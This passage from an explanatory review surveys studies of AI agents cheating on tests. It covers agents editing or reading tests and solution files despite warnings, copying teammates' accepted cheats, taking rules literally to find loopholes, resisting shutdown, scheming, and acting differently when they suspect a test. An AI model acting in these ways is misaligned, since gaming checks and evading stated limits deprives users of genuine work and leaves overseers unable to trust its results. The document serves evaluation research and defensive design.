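Prompt A is contradictory because no program can both match the description and pass every test. An agent that abandons the description to pass the tests has arguably chosen one of two conflicting instructions. That excuse is weaker for prompt B, which never mentions passing. Cheating was just as common there, but the harness reported failed tests and allowed further attempts, so the agent may have inferred that passing was the real aim.

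Prompt D also gave the agent an acceptable alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested this separately on the harder tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software. A strict prompt alone helped much less there. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of contradictory tasks with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 55% and 50%. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero without relying on the agent to follow instructions, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

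### Newer models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reported a similar experiment on 22 models. Each model attempted 23 security puzzles with three prompts. The baseline prompt set no restrictions. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching the internet for the solution or reading it from the test's own systems. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions in more detail and said that any of them would mean automatic failure. Agents tried to cheat, successfully or not, on 33.0% of tasks with the baseline prompt and 8.5% with the severe one.

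The baseline figure is debatable, because looking up a published solution may not break a rule if nobody has forbidden it. The 8.5% is harder to excuse. In four models, a warning increased cheating. Across the whole group, cheating also shifted from web searches towards attempts to get the answer from the test's own systems. Both warnings forbade those attempts as plainly as the searches, so naming a shortcut in the prompt doesn't always stop an agent from trying it.

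*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested whether agents would open a folder containing the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks, and varied how specific the prompt's warning was. A notice in the folder explained what it contained but didn't forbid reading it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a warning and 15.9% after a general request to avoid unintended shortcuts. The rate fell to 5.7% when the prompt mentioned a possible information leak, and to zero when it ruled out solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general request, in 59.8% of runs compared with 47.7% without a warning. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder and said not to read it.

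Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about the leak would close it. Their transcripts also show how literally an agent can take a rule. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it considered whether it could still run the programs inside.

In a chess experiment reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess, and the model used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang then looked for a short rewording that would change this without forbidding the engine, and the search took 41 versions. When "your ability" became "your own reasoning", the model used the engine in one of ten fresh games. Hoang argues that the first wording could fairly include the available tools, so the model had misjudged an unstated rule instead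 of knowingly breaking one. A reader, Brendan Long, replied that a test allows many attempts at the phrasing, while someone relying on an agent needs the right conduct the first time.

Text written by other agents can have an even larger effect than text written by the developer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat marked as accepted. Most also copied a cheat marked as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

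Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), but chance can't explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

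The wording of the tasks cannot alone explain it either, because every model faced the same scenarios, so the models must differ in how they respond. In July, CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found no link between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, and that its researchers pointed to training methods. Zhong and colleagues had found in 2025 that more capable models cheated more, so the relationship may depend on which models and tasks a study includes.

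A model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat often on another. Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, another test of cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. The label "cheater" is therefore too vague to predict much about how a model will behave on a particular test.

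### Four explanations

When a change of wording changes an agent's conduct, there are at least four possible reasons. The instruction may have been ambiguous. The model may be unstable, in the sense that it responds differently to prompts with the same meaning. It may have a tendency that some wordings trigger and others suppress. Or it may have inferred from the wording that it was being tested. The explanations lead to different predictions:

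| Explanation | Paraphrases | New settings | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Any wording that settles the conflict stops the misconduct | Trouble wherever instructions conflict, and a clear ranking fixes it there too | Little effect once the instruction is clear |
| Unstable model | Equivalent wordings give different rates, in no consistent direction | Results from one setting are a poor guide to the next | No consistent effect |
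| Triggered or suppressed tendency | Equivalent wordings give similar rates, while stressing the goal raises them | Misconduct returns where the prompt doesn't mention it | More misconduct as the agent has more to gain from it |
| Suspected test | Rates depend on how artificial the scene looks | Conduct in real use differs from conduct in tests | Dramatic stakes look staged, which may raise or lower the rate |

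The shutdown results fit the ambiguity explanation best. Ranking the instructions stopped resistance in several models, and raising the stakes didn't bring it back. But ambiguity doesn't explain why the same instruction worked less well in the system prompt, where its meaning was unchanged and its authority should have been greater. That looks more like instability, or something the models learned in training about which messages matter.

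Instability can't be the main cause of the larger effects. Small format changes can raise or lower a model's accuracy, as the tests with separators showed, but firmer warnings mostly reduced misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell at each step until it reached zero, whereas erratic responses to wording would have made it rise and fall. The exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's increase after a general warning, still need an explanation. A warning can reveal that a shortcut exists, and in one transcript Gemini considered whether it might be meant to use the solution.

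The evidence for a tendency is strongest when an agent's conduct carries over to a new task or continues despite a clear ban. In Vaid's experiment, agents that had seen an earlier cheat cheated about twice as often, even though that cheat was no longer part of the problem. In Kouremetis's, some agents kept trying shortcuts that the severe prompt had forbidden. If ambiguity had been the only cause, these attempts should have stopped once the prompt spelled out the rule. Such a tendency doesn't imply a wish to deceive or survive, since training that rewards finished tasks could make an agent more likely to finish them by any available route.

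An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is the hardest explanation to check, because it can make the agent's conduct better or worse. Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini models usually behaved better when they recognised a scene as a test. Sometimes they behaved worse, either because they treated the scene as fiction and played a misaligned AI, or because they concluded that it was testing their skill at deception. So wording that stops misconduct may work by making the scene seem less staged. Deleting the sentence about wiping the weights could have removed a reason to resist or a clue that the scene was staged, and the drop from 6.2% to 0.2% is consistent with both.

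These explanations can also be true together. An agent may have a mild tendency to finish tasks whatever the consequences, which appears only when instructions are ambiguous, and more often if the agent thinks it is in a game. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the shop's prompt tells its agent to settle every complaint without involving a person and to refuse refunds after 30 days. The agent starts giving late refunds, then stops when the developer adds that the 30-day limit takes priority.

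The developer could try three further tests:

1. State the same priority in ten different ways. If late refunds stop with some of them and continue with others, the model is unstable.
2. Give the agent a voucher tool with its own spending limit, and leave the priority between that limit and settling complaints unstated. If the agent stays within the refund limit but breaks the voucher limit, the new sentence fixed one case and left the underlying problem in place.
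3. Use real past requests, with ordinary amounts and names, alongside invented ones. A large difference would suggest that the agent reacts to signs of a test.

The voucher test alone doesn't show whether the agent's conduct comes from ambiguous wording or from a tendency to give money away, because the new limit brings back the conflict. The developer would also have to state what takes priority under that limit. If the agent then found some other way to give money away, ambiguity would be a poor explanation.

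### Evidence of ability and evidence of disposition

The same experiment can be good evidence about what an agent is able to do and poor evidence about what it tends to do. If S(P) is the agent's true success rate with prompt P, its ability on those tasks is at least as high as the rate with any prompt someone has tried:

ability ≥ S(P)

An agent that succeeds with one prompt can do the task, even if it fails with a hundred others. A failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt, or that the scoring program couldn't read the answer. A test with one prompt therefore gives a lower bound on ability, as long as the successes are real. Kouremetis's agents passed 41.5% of the puzzles with the baseline prompt but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the usual score overstated the ability they had shown.

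A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations, so one prompt can't settle it. Let b(w) be the probability of misconduct with wording w, and let π(w) be the share of real use in which the agent meets that wording. The average rate is

misconduct in use = Σ_w π(w) × b(w)

A test with one prompt measures a single b(w), which may differ from the average across wordings. Critics say that experiments stressing the goal in language companies rarely use find a high b(w) when the average is low. A test can also find a b(w) of zero when the average is above zero. For rare but serious harm, the highest b(w) among the wordings the agent is likely to meet matters more than the average.

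Researchers who add hints to a test can easily confuse evidence about an agent's ability with evidence about its goals. In *SchemeArena*, strategic hints helped agents carry out schemes, and o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach the high rates that Qwen models reached with light ones. Such hints partly supply missing ability, whereas an added long-term goal changes what the agent is trying to do. A single "scheming rate" that combined the two would leave a reader unsure whether a low score meant good conduct or a lack of skill.

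### How much assurance a clean test gives

Suppose an agent misbehaves with one prompt, the developer rewrites it, and the next 1,000 runs are clean. If the true rate of misconduct with the new prompt is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore make a rate above 0.3% unlikely, and the 100 clean runs in the BlueDot replication make a rate above 3% unlikely. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent would still misbehave about 3,000 times in a million requests.

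More runs would lower this limit, but only for the wording the developer tested. If a share f of the wordings an agent will meet can set off the misconduct, the chance of missing all of them with k wordings chosen at random is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of wordings trigger the problem (f = 1%), a test of 50 wordings has a 61% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 wordings to bring that chance below 5%. Running one of those wordings thousands of times wouldn't help. Two of Google DeepMind's ten prompt versions led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to scheme, so a researcher who picked one version at random would have had an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who picked five would still have had a 22% chance.

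It is also generous to assume that developers choose a prompt's wording at random. A developer who revises a prompt until the misconduct stops has chosen the wording because it gave a good result. Users, documents and other agents will then add text that nobody has selected in this way. A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* argues that extreme sensitivity to trigger phrases is in effect a misalignment problem, because people "will not succeed in avoiding all trigger phrases".

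Clearer prompts are still worth writing. They removed most of the misconduct in several of these experiments with almost no extra work, and an option to stop and ask a person helped some agents more than stricter language did. But where a mistake would be expensive, the developer can put the limit outside the prompt. The shop could change its refund tool to reject any order delivered more than 30 days ago. Then even an agent that misread the rule or treated the request as a puzzle could not pay out a late refund through that tool.
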